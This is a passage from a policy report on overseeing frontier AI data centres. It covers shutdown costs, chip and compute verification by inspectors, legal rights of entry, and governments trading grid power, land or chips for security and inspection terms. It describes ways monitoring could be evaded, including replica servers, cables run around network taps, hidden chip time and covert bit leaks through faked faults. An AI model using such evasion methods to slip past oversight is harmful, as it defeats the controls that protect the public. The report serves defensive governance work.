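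False alarms would be expensive. At Epoch AI's estimated prices, the 1-gigawatt campus in England would contain about $23 billion of computing hardware. If the chips last four years, each idle hour wastes about $660,000 of their value, or nearly $16 million a day. A mistaken two-week closure would cost roughly $220 million, before counting lost customers or a delayed model. A minister who had to pay that much might hesitate in a real emergency, but a government that never had to pay might use the power carelessly. A reasonable compromise would be to compensate operators that had followed the rules and pay nothing to those whose negligence caused the incident. Starting with network isolation would also reduce the cost, because a training run can sometimes continue inside the site while experts investigate.

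The most serious objection is that a shutdown might also stop other services that depend on the same building, such as a hospital's records system or a bank's payments, and so cause the kind of disruption it was supposed to prevent. *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025) warns that once AI is part of power grids, communications and finance, the consequences of switching it off could be too severe to accept. Clement-Jones's clause does not expressly require anyone to consider the people who use these services, whereas SB 1047 would have required developers to take account of disruption to critical infrastructure.

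Separating frontier training from public services to guard against theft would also reduce this danger if the training halls had their own power circuits, network connections and storage. A shutdown order could then apply to particular halls instead of the whole site. But the companies would have to maintain the separation after the site opened, even when moving a training job into an idle customer hall would save money.

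Separate halls don't help if the hospital relies on the dangerous model itself. The hospital then needs a fallback, such as an older model or a manual procedure, and should practise using it. A British shutdown order might have little effect on a model that runs in another country. ITPro reports an argument that Britain should rely less on foreign technology as well as having a kill switch. Using more domestic data centres would put more of the computers within reach of a British order, but a shutdown could then interrupt more British services.

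## How could inspectors get access, and what must the building provide?

Inspectors at a frontier training facility would want to know what equipment is there, how it is connected and what it has been doing. They can check the equipment and wiring largely by looking, but they need records and instruments to find out what the chips have computed. The building must have room for both the records and the instruments.

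### Checking the chips and their work

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) lists what inspectors could examine at a data centre, including each chip's identifying number, the chip models in use, the site's total computing power, its security measures, signs of tampering, and logs of what the chips have run.

Avellar and Grunewald (2026), in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*, describe how inspectors could visit a data centre to confirm that nobody has smuggled its chips elsewhere. Their procedure is meant for American export controls, but most of its steps would also suit a safety inspection. The company first sends an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, delivery records and the names of the staff who will guide the inspectors. On site, the inspectors compare a random sample of serial numbers with the inventory,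 photograph what they check and report any discrepancies.

Inspectors can keep the work manageable by checking a random sample of chips. The 1-gigawatt campus in England, with 770 MW of IT power and 72 chips in each 100-kilowatt rack, would hold about 554,000 chips. If a share *p* of the chips on the inventory is missing or fake, and inspectors check *n* of them at random, their chance of finding at least one missing or fake chip is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. If 1% are missing or fake, a sample of 300 gives a 95% chance, however large the site is. Checking that sample would take about 15 hours at three minutes a chip.

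The calculation assumes that inspectors can recognise a fake, which may be difficult. A 2026 American indictment accuses three men linked to the server maker Super Micro of conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Avellar and Grunewald recount that the alleged scheme used non-working replica servers with serial-number stickers, and that one defendant posed as an assistant from a local law firm during an inspection. They recommend that inspectors check their guides' credentials, look for altered labels and test whether the machines work. A stronger check is to verify a running chip's identity using a cryptographic key stored inside it.

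Inspectors who sample only from the operator's inventory would also miss any chips the operator left off it. To find those chips, they would have to walk through the halls with the rack map and look for equipment it doesn't show.

Checking that declared work matches actual work is harder. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) describes "compute accounting", in which the operator keeps a register of what its chips did and inspectors test the register, partly by rerunning samples of the work. The operator then has to show that the chip time not accounted for is too little for a forbidden training run.

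That leftover time has to be small. If each chip does roughly 10^15 useful operations a second, 10^26 operations take about 28 million chip-hours. The English campus has about 400 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so an unexplained 7% of one month would be enough for a training run of that size. A company that spread the run over a year would need only about 0.6% of the site's time.

Inspectors can check the register against electricity meters, which show roughly how busy the chips are. But even detailed power data from inside a data centre cannot yet reliably show what kind of work the chips are doing, according to *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 report by Harack, Trager and colleagues from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

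### Scheduled visits, constant monitoring and short notice

Routine inspections follow a schedule or an annual quota. The New START treaty allowed the United States and Russia 18 inspections each per year, for narrow tasks such as counting the warheads on a missile. The first visit to a data centre would be the most thorough, and inspectors would use it to compare the whole building with its drawings. Harack and colleagues think inspectors could then return after repairs and upgrades, and for random checks. They think examining every chip in detail at short intervals is infeasible.

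Continuous inspection keeps people or instruments on site all the time. Under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, thirty American inspectors lived beside a missile factory at Votkinsk in Russia for thirteen years and watched every truck that left. Their counterparts did the same at a plant in Utah. This method would suit a data centre's loading dock, because chips arrive and leave all year. In one study that Avellar and Grunewald cite, a computing centre replaced about 0.45% of its chips a year. At that rate, the English campus would replace about 2,500 a year, or seven a day.

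Inspectors who suspect a breach might also visit at short notice, which is known in arms control as a challenge inspection. Such a visit could reveal undeclared chips or altered wiring, but probably not a forbidden training run in progress, because engineers can stop a job in seconds, before the inspectors get inside. Short-notice visits are therefore much more useful if the site already keeps records that its operator cannot alter.

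Treaty history gives some support for putting continuous monitoring first. *How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, Alva Myrdal Centre, Uppsala, June 2026) analysed 99 compliance mechanisms from 33 treaties signed between 1959 and 2015. In treaties between two countries, the parties inspected each other 95% of the time. Treaties with many members used inspectors from an international institution in 47% of cases, and these inspectors relied on remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as national ones did. The paper recommends continuous monitoring of computing as the main method for an AI treaty, with on-site inspection as a backup.

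This pattern in past treaties does not show which method catches more cheating. Remote monitoring also works well for nuclear material partly because a camera can show whether a container has moved, but it cannot show what a chip is computing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues acknowledge other limits to the comparison. The same chips can train a medical model or a cyberweapon, and inspection rules for AI would need constant revision. Staffing would also be difficult because international inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior engineers at frontier AI companies may earn $500,000 to $3 million.

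Their most useful suggestion may be automatic triggers for challenge inspections. They found that states tend not to demand a challenge inspection when the suspected country has a powerful ally, so they suggest letting unusual computing activity trigger one without a formal accusation. A national regulator could similarly send inspectors within a day whenever a hall's power use differed by more than an agreed amount from what its declared work would need. No official would then have to decide whether to offend a large investor.

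### Physical access in place of new technology

Wasil and colleagues identified ten verification methods in 2024. Five need no cooperation from the country under suspicion: remote sensing, whistleblowers, energy monitoring, customs data and financial intelligence. Three require access to data centres, chip factories and AI developers. The other two, location tracking and automatic reporting, require features in the chips. The methods also depend on one another. For example, data centre inspections would probably not detect a forbidden training run unless the chips kept activity logs.

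A determined state could falsify any logs that today's chips keep. Scher and Thiergart argue that physical access can often make up for missing technology. For example, future chips might be able to prove their location securely, but inspectors could already count chips and install cameras to check that none are removed.

Another substitute is to wire a group of, say, 128 chips together with fast links but give the group only a slow link to everything else. The group could still be used to answer users' questions, but not efficiently for a large training run. Inspectors could confirm the wiring without reading any code. On a campus that both trains models and serves customers, a regulator could use this method to keep the halls that serve customers from being used for training.

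*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) also rates physical inspection as deployable now, although it is labour-intensive and cannot give continuous coverage. The same review describes a four-level scale for AI audits. The top level is designed to detect active deception and combines short-notice visits with hardware tests and continuous monitoring. The scale's creators judged it not yet feasible. These ratings are expert judgements, since nobody has run a full inspection regime at an AI data centre. They suggest that inspectors could soon catch a careless operator but could not reliably catch a government determined to cheat.

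*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It describes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in chips, taps on the network cables, sensors that measure things like power use, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. Interviews and whistleblower programmes need the least preparation. The chip features, taps and sensors can probably be evaded until researchers make substantial progress.

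Two more detailed schemes are meant to let inspectors check what the chips did without learning the company's secrets. Both use cryptographic commitments, which are short strings computed from a piece of data. A commitment reveals nothing useful about the data, but if the company later produces the data, anyone can check that it matches. Inspectors can hold commitments to everything that crossed a cable and later ask the company to produce a small random part of that data.

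In Harack and colleagues' scheme, the chips or special network equipment at the company's site produce the commitments. The company then sends the chosen data to a neutral data centre that both sides have helped to build and inspect. Software there checks the data against the rules and reports only the result. Harack and colleagues think such a system could work within a few years of serious effort.

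*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a 2026 working draft by Cankaya, proposes checking the computation on the company's premises. The design assumes two rival states that trust neither each other nor each other's chips. Network taps copy the traffic and send out only cryptographic commitments to it. When the inspecting side challenges a sample, the data goes to a small isolated computer room inside the facility. There, three separate clusters, one trusted by each state and one by a third party, repeat the calculation, and a result leaves the room only if their results match.

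On-site checking fits a site built to Security Level 5 better, because sensitive data never leaves the facility, even in encrypted form. A neutral data centre would spare each campus from building its own checking room, but it would also give thieves another place to steal the weights.

Cankaya treats physical security as a prerequisite. Guards, cameras or sensors have to show who enters, which machines they touch and whether anyone has moved the taps' cables. If an engineer could run one hidden cable around a tap, the sealed record would be incomplete and nobody would know. In the draft, Cankaya acknowledges unsolved problems, including how to install the taps securely and power them. Training is also harder to cover than inference, because the chips in a training run exchange so much data that the monitored area may have to include the whole cluster.

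### What to put in the building

These proposals are mostly about computers, but several of them need space or access that a developer has to plan for.

| Feature | What inspectors would use it for | When to provide it |
|---|---|---|
| Few cable entries, with routes open to view | Confirming that no cable bypasses the taps | Design |
| Space and power for taps at every outside connection | Recording commitments to the traffic | Design, or later if there is room |
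| Isolated room for about three racks | Re-running samples of the work | Design |
| Separate power meter for each hall | Comparing electricity with declared work | With the electrical plant |
| Mountings for overlapping cameras | Detecting tampering or removal of chips | Any time |
| One goods entrance with an inspection bay | Checking chips in and out | Site layout |
| Inspectors' office and private interview room | Daily work, and talking to staff out of earshot | Site layout |

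Where inspectors put the taps depends on what they want to learn. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) places them at the uplink, where the whole cluster connects to the outside world. This needs the fewest devices, although a site with two telecoms entries for reliability would need taps at both. But uplink taps miss the traffic between chips during training. They would record training data coming in and a finished model going out, so inspectors could more easily tell that a model had left than how the company had trained it.

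Open cable routes conflict with the SL5 draft, which puts some of the traffic between buildings in hardened, alarmed conduits. It would make sense for inspectors to trace and photograph the cables before the builders close the conduits, then fit numbered seals that show if anyone reopens a conduit. On a finished campus, someone would have to reopen every conduit first.

The checking room is small, since three dense racks would draw about 300 kilowatts, or less than 0.05% of the campus's IT power. But it needs better shielding than the halls around it, because the inspecting side's own machines handle the company's data there, and Cankaya warns that a leak of even a few bits could matter. A slow leak from a data hall may not matter much to inspectors who are looking for large hidden workloads.

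Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing each camera in view of another, so that anyone who tampers with it is filmed. Each camera should also sign its footage with a key stored in its hardware, because AI can now generate convincing live video of a hall that does not exist. The International Atomic Energy Agency has cameras built for this kind of work, but they are not on general sale.

Power meters should record averages over minutes. Harack and colleagues note that someone who samples a chip's power use 1,000 times a second can extract data from it. Combined readings for a whole hall do not carry the same risk and still show whether the hall is busy.

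Their report also advises keeping AI facilities away from military equipment and other assets too sensitive for inspectors to see. A data centre on an army base would be well guarded, but foreign inspectors might never be allowed in. Even a national regulator could face long delays while the armed forces vetted its staff. Building the data centre on land next to the base, with its own entrance, would keep the guards close and avoid most of the problem.

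The whole system has to be cheap enough for companies to accept. Cankaya aims for a system that costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. For the English campus, with about $23 billion of computing hardware, 1% would be $230 million. Most of that would presumably go on taps and other electronics, which a company can add later. The gates, rooms and cable routes cost far less and are worth asking a developer to include now.

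### Who has a legal right to enter?

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents and information, and evaluate a model through an online connection or other technical means, including by examining source code. These powers over models do not include a right to enter premises.

Inspectors have a less direct route when the same company makes both an AI system, meaning a product such as a chatbot, and the model inside it. The Act gives the Commission's AI Office the powers of a market surveillance authority over such systems, and EU product law lets these authorities make unannounced inspections and enter business premises. These powers might allow a visit to a company's offices. It is much less clear that they would cover a landlord's data centre where a model is still in training and nobody has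 yet put a product on the market. They would not give EU officials a right to enter a site in Texas or England.

American law has no general right of entry for AI oversight either. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). Evaluators who work alongside the engineers could learn more about a model than visitors to a data hall. But at a leased site like Abilene, a law that applied only to the AI company might leave the evaluators without access to the cables, power meters and loading dock. The draft would be more useful for site inspection if it also covered the landlord.

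The US Constitution also limits entry. The Supreme Court ruled in 1978 that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if a business refuses to let them in. They can get one without evidence of a particular breach by showing that the visit is part of a neutral inspection plan. Courts make an exception for a few closely regulated industries, such as firearms dealing and mining. AI training does not have that status today, so an AI inspection law should set out how sites are chosen and how inspectors get warrants.

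Export control is the closest existing precedent for counting AI chips. The US Bureau of Industry and Security requires certain foreign data centres to keep inventory logs and report twice a year, in return for easier access to American chips. Avellar and Grunewald suggest that accredited private auditors could do some of the inspections, since the bureau is short of staff, but no accreditation scheme exists yet. These checks cover where the chips are and who controls them, but not whether a model being trained on them is dangerous.

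In England, several officials could already enter the 1-gigawatt campus for other purposes.

| Visitor | What the visitor may check |
|---|---|
| Council planning officer | Whether the buildings, fences and use of the land match the permission |
| Environment Agency officer | Generators, fuel, emissions and the records about them |
| Network company's staff | The company's own lines, switches and meters |
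| Health and safety inspector | Dangers to workers, such as live equipment |
| Ofcom inspector, if the current Bill passes | Security of the systems behind the data centre service |

None of them could demand to see training logs or question an engineer about a model. A council could authorise an AI specialist to join a planning visit, but only to help answer a planning question. If the council used the visit to look into a training run, the company could challenge that in court.

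An AI inspection law could still adopt two rules from these ordinary powers. Environment Agency officers can install monitoring equipment on a site and leave it there, and an AI inspectorate would need a similar power for its taps and meters. A planning officer who discloses a trade secret learned on a visit commits an offence, unless the disclosure was part of the officer's duties. The electricity industry also records a large site's consumption every half-hour, so a regulator with legal authority to see those figures could begin checking them before any inspector visited.

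### Inspectors as a security risk

The SL5 draft's clearance and two-person rules are meant to keep outsiders away from the most sensitive equipment, but inspectors are outsiders who ask to see that equipment, sometimes at short notice. A hostile intelligence service could exploit their access by recruiting an inspector or placing an agent in the inspectorate.

Harack and colleagues think there is little danger in letting an inspector look around a data hall. The inspector would see the layout, machines and cables, which are what the inspection is for, but could not read model weights by looking at a rack. They point out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted inspections at much more sensitive missile sites. This is persuasive about the risk to model weights from looking. But an inspector might also learn where the guards stand or how a company connects its chips, which competitors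 would like to know, and could leave behind a coin-sized device.

Some inspection methods that avoid site visits don't work well at a highly secure site. Avellar and Grunewald describe a way to locate chips by timing their replies to trusted servers, but a chip in a Weight Enclave has no outside connection, so it can't reply. Live video needs a link out of the building, and location tags on photographs usually rely on satellite signals that a radio-shielded hall blocks. Avellar and Grunewald also propose asking a company to send randomly chosen chips to a nearby embassy within 24 to 48 hours, but a security officer might reasonably object to any used hardware leaving the site. So the better a site protects its weights, the more its inspectors will have to do in person or with equipment installed inside.

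**Clearance.** The government can vet inspectors as thoroughly as the company's own staff are vetted, and cleared inspectors could enter quickly and without an escort. This would suit a national regulator with a small permanent team, much like the resident inspectors at American nuclear plants. The host government has no good way to vet inspectors from a rival state, so clearance would not suit them. Clearance also takes time and shrinks an already small pool of recruits.

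People without the top clearance can enter with an escort, and any site that admits repair technicians will need a procedure for this anyway. But the company decides where the escort leads, so inspectors should choose which racks to visit from a random list that the company has not seen. The company also needs enough escorts on every shift, or it can delay a short-notice visit by saying that nobody is free.

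**Managed access** is inspection under agreed limits, so that inspectors can check compliance without seeing unrelated secrets. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets a site remove sensitive papers, cover displays and equipment, log off computers and have inspectors choose rooms at random. If the site restricts access, it must make every reasonable effort to show its compliance by other means. At the English campus, engineers could lock their screens and cover the labels on unrelated equipment. The inspectors could leave their phones at the gate and use a camera that both sides had examined, and a security officer could review the pictures before they left the site. The two sides need to put the limits in writing before the first visit, because a dispute at the door would give someone time to move evidence.

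**Instruments** can do much of the routine monitoring, so fewer people need to go in. *Hardware-Enabled Verifiability as a Data Center Security Property* (Aarne, 2025) argues that operators should treat the ability to prove what a site is running as a security goal in itself. Tamper-evident cameras and logged entry controls would help an operator catch dishonest employees, and the operator could show the same records to outside auditors. This makes it easier to persuade a company that already wants SL5 to accept inspection.

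But an instrument made by the inspecting side could be a spying device. In Cankaya's design, the company receives a copy of everything the taps send out and repeats the calculation to check that the signal contains nothing else. This leaves a small gap, because an untrustworthy machine in the checking room can fake failures, each of which can pass one bit of information to the machine's owner. An encryption key is often 256 bits long, so at one fake failure a week, leaking a key would take almost five years. The two sides therefore need to agree how many faults they will tolerate before they investigate, and the company should change its keys faster than they could be leaked.

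People still have to install the instruments, repair them and examine them for tampering. For these visits, Cankaya suggests teams of inspectors from different backgrounds who watch one another. A national regulator could reasonably rely on a few resident inspectors with security clearance, with escorts and managed access for visiting specialists. Rival states would need to rely more on instruments and send people in rarely, under tighter limits. Both arrangements need the same office, checking room and cable access, so a developer can provide them before anyone decides who the inspectors will be.

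## Can governments exchange land and power for security and access?

No law yet requires a developer to build open cable routes, an inspectors' office or a checking room, but a government may be able to bargain for them. If it controls something the developer badly wants, such as a grid connection, public land or a licence to import chips, it can attach conditions that it could not impose by ordinary regulation.

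### How the exchange works

The government's bargaining power comes from scarcity, and in Britain the scarce item is electricity. *UK energy regulator demands guarantees to stem 'speculative' data centers* (Bambridge, 2026) reports that the queue of projects waiting for grid power has grown from 41 GW to 125 GW. *Britain's data centre boom is a queue* (Anthony at GridteamAI, 2026) finds about 73 GW of data centres in the energy regulator's consultation paper, though Bambridge quotes the regulator as saying at least 80 GW. The 40 largest of these projects total 31.4 GW, or about 785 MW each. The government thinks the UK needs roughly 4 GW of additional data centre capacity by 2030, so about five projects of that average size would be enough. Many of the requests are speculative, but even if only a tenth of the 73 GW were real, ministers would have nearly twice as much to choose from as they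 need.

Suppose the developer of the 1-gigawatt campus in England expects a grid connection in 2034, and ministers can arrange one for 2029. In return, they ask for guard posts, separate breakers for each hall, and entry for staff of the AI Security Institute. The developer would weigh the cost of these terms against the cost of waiting five more years. A contract does not have to pass the six tests for planning conditions, so it could give AI inspectors a right of entry. It could also limit the size of training runs, although someone would still have to find a way to check compliance.

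The law restricts what governments can ask for. English courts can overturn a decision if a minister used a power for a purpose Parliament did not intend, so ministers who hand out grid capacity should be able to explain why a secure site has a better claim to it. American courts limit the conditions a government may attach to a benefit, particularly where they affect constitutional rights. A government usually has more freedom when it acts as a landlord or a customer.

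### The UK's Data Centre Covenant

HM Treasury published the covenant on 28 October 2026. *Data Centre Covenant* (Woollacott, 2026) quotes the government's summary of the bargain as faster and more certain delivery "in return for responsible development". The government encourages all data centres to meet five tests, and "strategic" ones must meet them to get extra help. Four of the tests cover energy costs, investment in the local community, environmental standards, and jobs and suppliers.

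The fifth test is about security. Bot Mutiny's *UK Data Centre Covenant Sets Five Tests for Data Centres* (2026) lists its contents:

- Data centres should provide secure and reliable computing for the NHS and other public services.
- They should work with national technical authorities, including the National Cyber Security Centre.
- They should share relevant information with government.
- They should take part in government exercises on prioritising essential services.

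The second item could be the most useful for a frontier training facility. If the authorities involved included the National Protective Security Authority, its advisers could comment on fences and guard posts while the developer was still designing them. But the developer could consult the advisers and then reject their advice. The duty to share information does not specify what is relevant, and it gives nobody a right to enter. The exercises concern which services get computing when it is scarce. The same staff could practise an emergency shutdown on the same day, though the test does not require this.

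In return, the government offers strategic sites four kinds of help with electricity. It will reserve grid connections for them and give them capacity that other projects release. It will look for places with spare capacity before 2030, and it will help strategic sites take over connection contracts from other data centres. It will also let projects generate power on site until their grid connection is ready, but only if they are "exceptionally strategic". Clark and colleagues mention gas turbines as an example of on-site generation.

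That last reward could make a site harder to shut down, because it gives the site a second source of power. The government has promised a tightly controlled framework for these plants but has not yet published the details, so it could still require an emergency shut-off that officials have tested. It would be odd to let the most important sites have this extra power without an agreed way to turn it off.

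The government's only means of enforcement is to withhold the help. Bot Mutiny found no penalty for missing a test. The government has yet to define "strategic", but has promised a definition and additional criteria for these projects "in due course". Those criteria are an obvious place to add requirements on physical security, shutdown equipment and inspection. Lawyers quoted in Law360's *UK Data Centre Covenant May Cloud Investment Decisions* warn that uncertainty about the conditions could complicate investment decisions. Publishing firm security terms soon would therefore also help developers, who could work out the cost of meeting them before buying land.

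It is also unclear how much the government can deliver. *Healey's grid pledge faces test as data centre pipeline stalls* (Koopman, 2026) points out that some projects are stuck in planning, where a faster connection does not help. *UK's biggest AI supercomputer may have to wait until 2030s* (Euronews, 2026) describes a flagship project that may not get enough power this decade. A developer will not accept demanding terms in return for a connection date that the network company cannot meet.

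### AI Growth Zones

The UK has a second exchange of this kind, the five AI Growth Zones. *AI Growth Zones*, the UK government's guidance for applicants, requires a site to show that it can get at least 500 MW of power by 2030 and have 100 acres ready for building by 2028. The site also needs water, a credible route to planning permission and support from the local authority. None of the criteria concerns security or inspection.

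The land requirement shows how this omission could cause problems. A square site of the minimum 100 acres has sides of about 636 metres. If security advisers wanted a strip of clear ground 100 metres wide inside the fence, it would take up more than half of the site. The applicant would then have to give up either the strip or much of the computing space. Larger sites do score better, but the reason given is room to expand.

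The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Delivering AI Growth Zones* (2025) estimates that its package of benefits could bring power to a site up to five years sooner and save a 500 MW data centre up to £80 million a year on electricity. The discount is highest in Scotland, at up to £24 per megawatt-hour, because data centres there can use wind power that the grid cannot carry south. At Epoch AI's prices, a 500 MW data centre would hold about $11.5 billion of computing hardware. Cankaya hopes that the equipment for verifying a site's work could cost as little as 1% of its hardware. That would be $115 million here, most of which one year of the full discount would cover.

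The department gives each zone an account manager and a taskforce, with one group working on benefits for local people and another on getting the site built. A third group could work on security and inspection, and give its advice before the layout is final.

This would work only if the government chose sites early enough. *Zoned by the Applicants* (EuropeanPowell, 2026) describes research by the campaign group Spotlight on Corruption on the zone in the North East. Planners had approved ten large data centres in the region in March 2025, six months before ministers announced the zone, and there were no plans for more. EuropeanPowell advised on the research and is a critic of the programme, but the dates matter regardless of one's view of the policy. A developer who already has permission can still accept new terms, but may have to go back to the council if those terms affect the layout.

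### Leases on American federal land

The United States came closer than Britain to asking for oversight of the AI itself. In *Statement by President Biden on the Executive Order* (2025), Biden announced that the Departments of Defense and Energy would lease federal sites to private companies for frontier AI infrastructure. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Advancing United States Leadership in Artificial Intelligence Infrastructure* (2025), is dated 14 January 2025, six days before Biden left office.

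The companies would pay for, own and run the data centres. According to Converge Digest, the leases would require them to maintain strict security, including access controls and cyber security measures, and to supply the sites with clean power. The order also provided for evaluating how the models developed there would affect national security, which few other siting arrangements have done.

The government would have enforced these terms through the leases. The American Public Power Association describes the obligations as contractual, and the White House presented them as a way to hold developers accountable. A lease can give the landlord the right to enter the site and to end the lease after a serious breach. But a department would hesitate to evict a tenant who had spent $40 billion on buildings and computers, so smaller remedies, such as fines or a ban on expansion, would probably be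 more useful.

President Trump revoked the order on 23 July 2025, after 190 days, before its terms could be tried. Its replacement, in the Federal Register (2025), offers qualifying projects financial support, which could include loans, grants, tax incentives and agreements to buy what the projects produce. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Accelerates Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* (2025) describes the change as a way to remove lengthy and complex regulation that could delay projects. The new order directs agencies to protect national security when providing this support, but omits the earlier terms on evaluating models.

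Leasing has continued. In July 2025 the Department of Energy chose four of its sites for AI data centres: Idaho National Laboratory, Oak Ridge, Paducah and Savannah River. More recently, DCD's *US considering 35 data center-related developments on public land, land records say* counted 17 proposed campuses among the 35 developments. Departments can still put security and access terms in each lease, although no general order now requires them to ask for evaluations.

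The Department of Energy's nuclear sites are on federal land and already have controlled perimeters, armed guards and staff who know how to handle secrets. A data centre built there could share some of these. But inspectors could face the same delays as at an army base, so the lease should give the data centre its own entrance and set a time limit for the department to admit inspectors.

### Australia's mandatory standards

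Australia's federal government published its *Expectations of data centres and AI infrastructure developers* in March 2026. On 26 August the National Cabinet, which brings together the federal, state and territory leaders, backed a plan to turn these into mandatory standards for large data centres. Legislation should follow in early 2027.

Mansour, Webb and colleagues (2026), in *Nine governments, one rulebook*, set out what the leaders endorsed. On energy, operators will have to:

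- pay for new power supply that adds at least as much to the grid as they take from it;
- pay their full share of connection costs;
- use energy efficiently;
- reduce or shift their demand when the grid is under strain.

The standards will also require operators to use little water and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The land-use rules, which are the least developed part of the standards, should steer large sites away from places where they would displace housing.

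The standards that the leaders endorsed do not cover security. Operators' security obligations come from Australia's critical infrastructure law, which could miss a site that trains only its owner's models. Under one of the standards, the legislation is to include conditions "associated with delivering AI training", but Mansour and colleagues could not tell what this meant. It might cover the training of AI models, or only courses that teach people to use AI.

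Mansour and colleagues expect that a developer will have to comply with the proposed duties before it can sign a connection agreement with the transmission network. New South Wales plans to legislate for this, and its transmission company already requires compliance with several of the duties before it will connect a site. A government could add a security plan or an approved shutdown control to these requirements, and the developer would then have to provide it before the computers had any grid power.

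Australia's approach is also less voluntary than Britain's. A British developer can ignore the covenant and wait its turn in the queue, but a large Australian data centre that needs the grid will not have that option. The agreement between nine governments should stop a developer from playing one state off against another on these points. Australia has not yet settled the size thresholds or tested the rules on a real project, and it will consult industry first.

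### Chips for foreign data centres

A government that wants influence over a data centre abroad has no planning powers there and cannot offer a grid connection. The United States can offer chips, because the most advanced AI chips come from American companies and exporting them to many countries requires a licence.

Under a programme that began in 2024, the US Bureau of Industry and Security can approve a foreign data centre in advance, so that suppliers do not need a separate licence for each shipment of chips. The operator must describe its physical and computer security, keep inventories, report to the bureau and agree to on-site reviews by American officials. These reviews are the best existing example of inspection in exchange for access to a scarce resource, though they concern the chips rather than the safety of the models.

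A broader rule issued in January 2025 would have made large chip exports to many countries depend on security standards at the data centres receiving them. In May, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced that it would withdraw the rule.

The same week, President Trump announced an agreement with the United Arab Emirates on a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi. American companies were to operate the data centres. The UAE promised to bring its national security rules closer to American ones and to keep American technology from being diverted to others. These promises could help protect the chips and perhaps the weights, but the published summaries did not include a right for American officials to examine training runs.

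In November 2025 the US Commerce Department approved the sale of up to 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42, the Emirati company building the campus, on the condition that G42 meet security and reporting requirements. At 72 chips to a 100-kilowatt rack, those chips would need about 49 MW of IT power. The full campus would have some 3,850 MW, so filling it would take nearly 80 approvals of that size, and Washington could check compliance before each one. The first approval shows that the exchange can work on a small scale, but OpenAI had not signed a lease as of September, so nobody has yet tested the exchange on a frontier training facility there.

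Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026) explains why such terms may not be enough. Guards and inspections can reduce the most familiar dangers, theft and sabotage, but local law is harder to deal with because even a close ally may be able to compel a company to disclose data or change its operations. If the terms of an export licence conflict with a local court order, staff on site have to choose which to break.

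Bargaining power can also move to the host country. Before construction, the United States has the chips and several countries compete to receive them. Once American companies depend on a campus that would take years to replace, the host can threaten to restrict it during a dispute. Brookings compares this with the world's reliance on chip factories in Taiwan, but accepts that data centres are unlikely to become so concentrated. Washington would keep some influence because the campus would need replacement chips every few years, but withholding them would also hurt the American company using the site.

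No agreement with the host can guarantee a site's physical safety, as the Gulf strikes showed. Brookings wants governments to decide which kinds of work can go to which countries, and on what conditions. It does not conclude that companies should keep everything at home, and it plans further papers on how to compare the risks. Governments could reasonably allow ordinary inference in many countries and set much stricter terms for training.

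### After the site opens

A developer's reasons to comply may weaken once it has what it wanted. The risk depends on how the government delivers the benefit.

| Benefit | When the developer gets it | What the government can still withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier grid connection | Mostly before opening | Capacity for later buildings |
| Cheaper electricity | Every year | The next year's discount |
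| Public land | At the start, under a continuing lease | Renewal, or the lease itself after a serious breach |
| Imported chips | In batches | Later batches and replacements |
| Public loans | In instalments | Any money not yet paid |

British developers want an earlier grid connection most, but it is among the hardest benefits to take back. Ministers could therefore release power in stages. The 1-gigawatt campus might receive 200 MW at a time, with each stage depending on a visit from security advisers to the halls already built. After the last stage, the government would need other leverage over the operator, such as the electricity discount or a large deposit that the operator would lose after a serious breach.

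The covenant's security test calls for data centres to provide computing for the NHS, which could make ministers reluctant to withdraw support from a site that hospitals rely on. Contracts should therefore include penalties that hurt the operator without interrupting the service. Keeping frontier training in separate halls would also help.

Governments can also abandon the policy. The American land order lasted about six months, and the broader chip rule never took practical effect. Terms in a signed lease are harder to drop than those in an executive order, because both parties must usually agree to any change, but a later government could still choose not to enforce them. Physical features would outlast the policy, as with the lapsed American chemical programme, so it makes sense to ask for those first.

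### Is it a good substitute for regulation?

The main advantage of an exchange is speed. Ministers could put security terms into the definition of a strategic data centre within months, while a new licensing law would probably take years. Developers are also less likely to challenge terms they have accepted, and both sides would learn what an inspection costs before Parliament had to write rules for everyone.

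An exchange of land and power for security and access covers only companies that want what the government offers. A developer with private land, an existing grid connection or its own gas turbines can decline. Such developers may be the ones with the most money and the least interest in being overseen. The exchange also works less well for sites already running, unless their owners want to expand. A government worried about a particular company cannot assume that the company will ever need its help.

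Competition between countries weakens the terms each government can demand. Brookings notes that some governments attract AI infrastructure with cheap energy, quick permits and large subsidies, and Gulf states can also invest in the AI companies. Britain is in a weak position. Clark and colleagues cite research that powering a data centre there costs four times as much as in the United States. If Britain required resident inspectors and another country required nothing, a company free to choose might well go elsewhere. But modest requirements, such as guard posts and spare conduits, are unlikely to drive a company away if the alternative is a five-year wait for power.

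Officials who want investment may also give too much away. According to EuropeanPowell, Spotlight on Corruption found that businesses made up 79.3% of the organisations at ministers' meetings on data centres between July 2024 and June 2026. Ministers have to meet the companies that will build the sites, so this figure does not prove that they struck a bad bargain, but the public cannot judge a private agreement it has not seen. Governments could publish standard security and access terms, keep only the sensitive details confidential, and report each year which sites had met those terms.

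The exchange would work best if several governments asked for similar things. In Australia, nine governments have agreed on common terms for energy and water. Agreement between countries would be harder, but the United States could persuade others to join by attaching the same site standard to its chip exports and its federal leases. A company would then gain little by moving a campus to avoid a fence or an inspectors' room, because it would need the same features to get chips at the new site.

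## Could developers avoid these controls, and would anyone notice?

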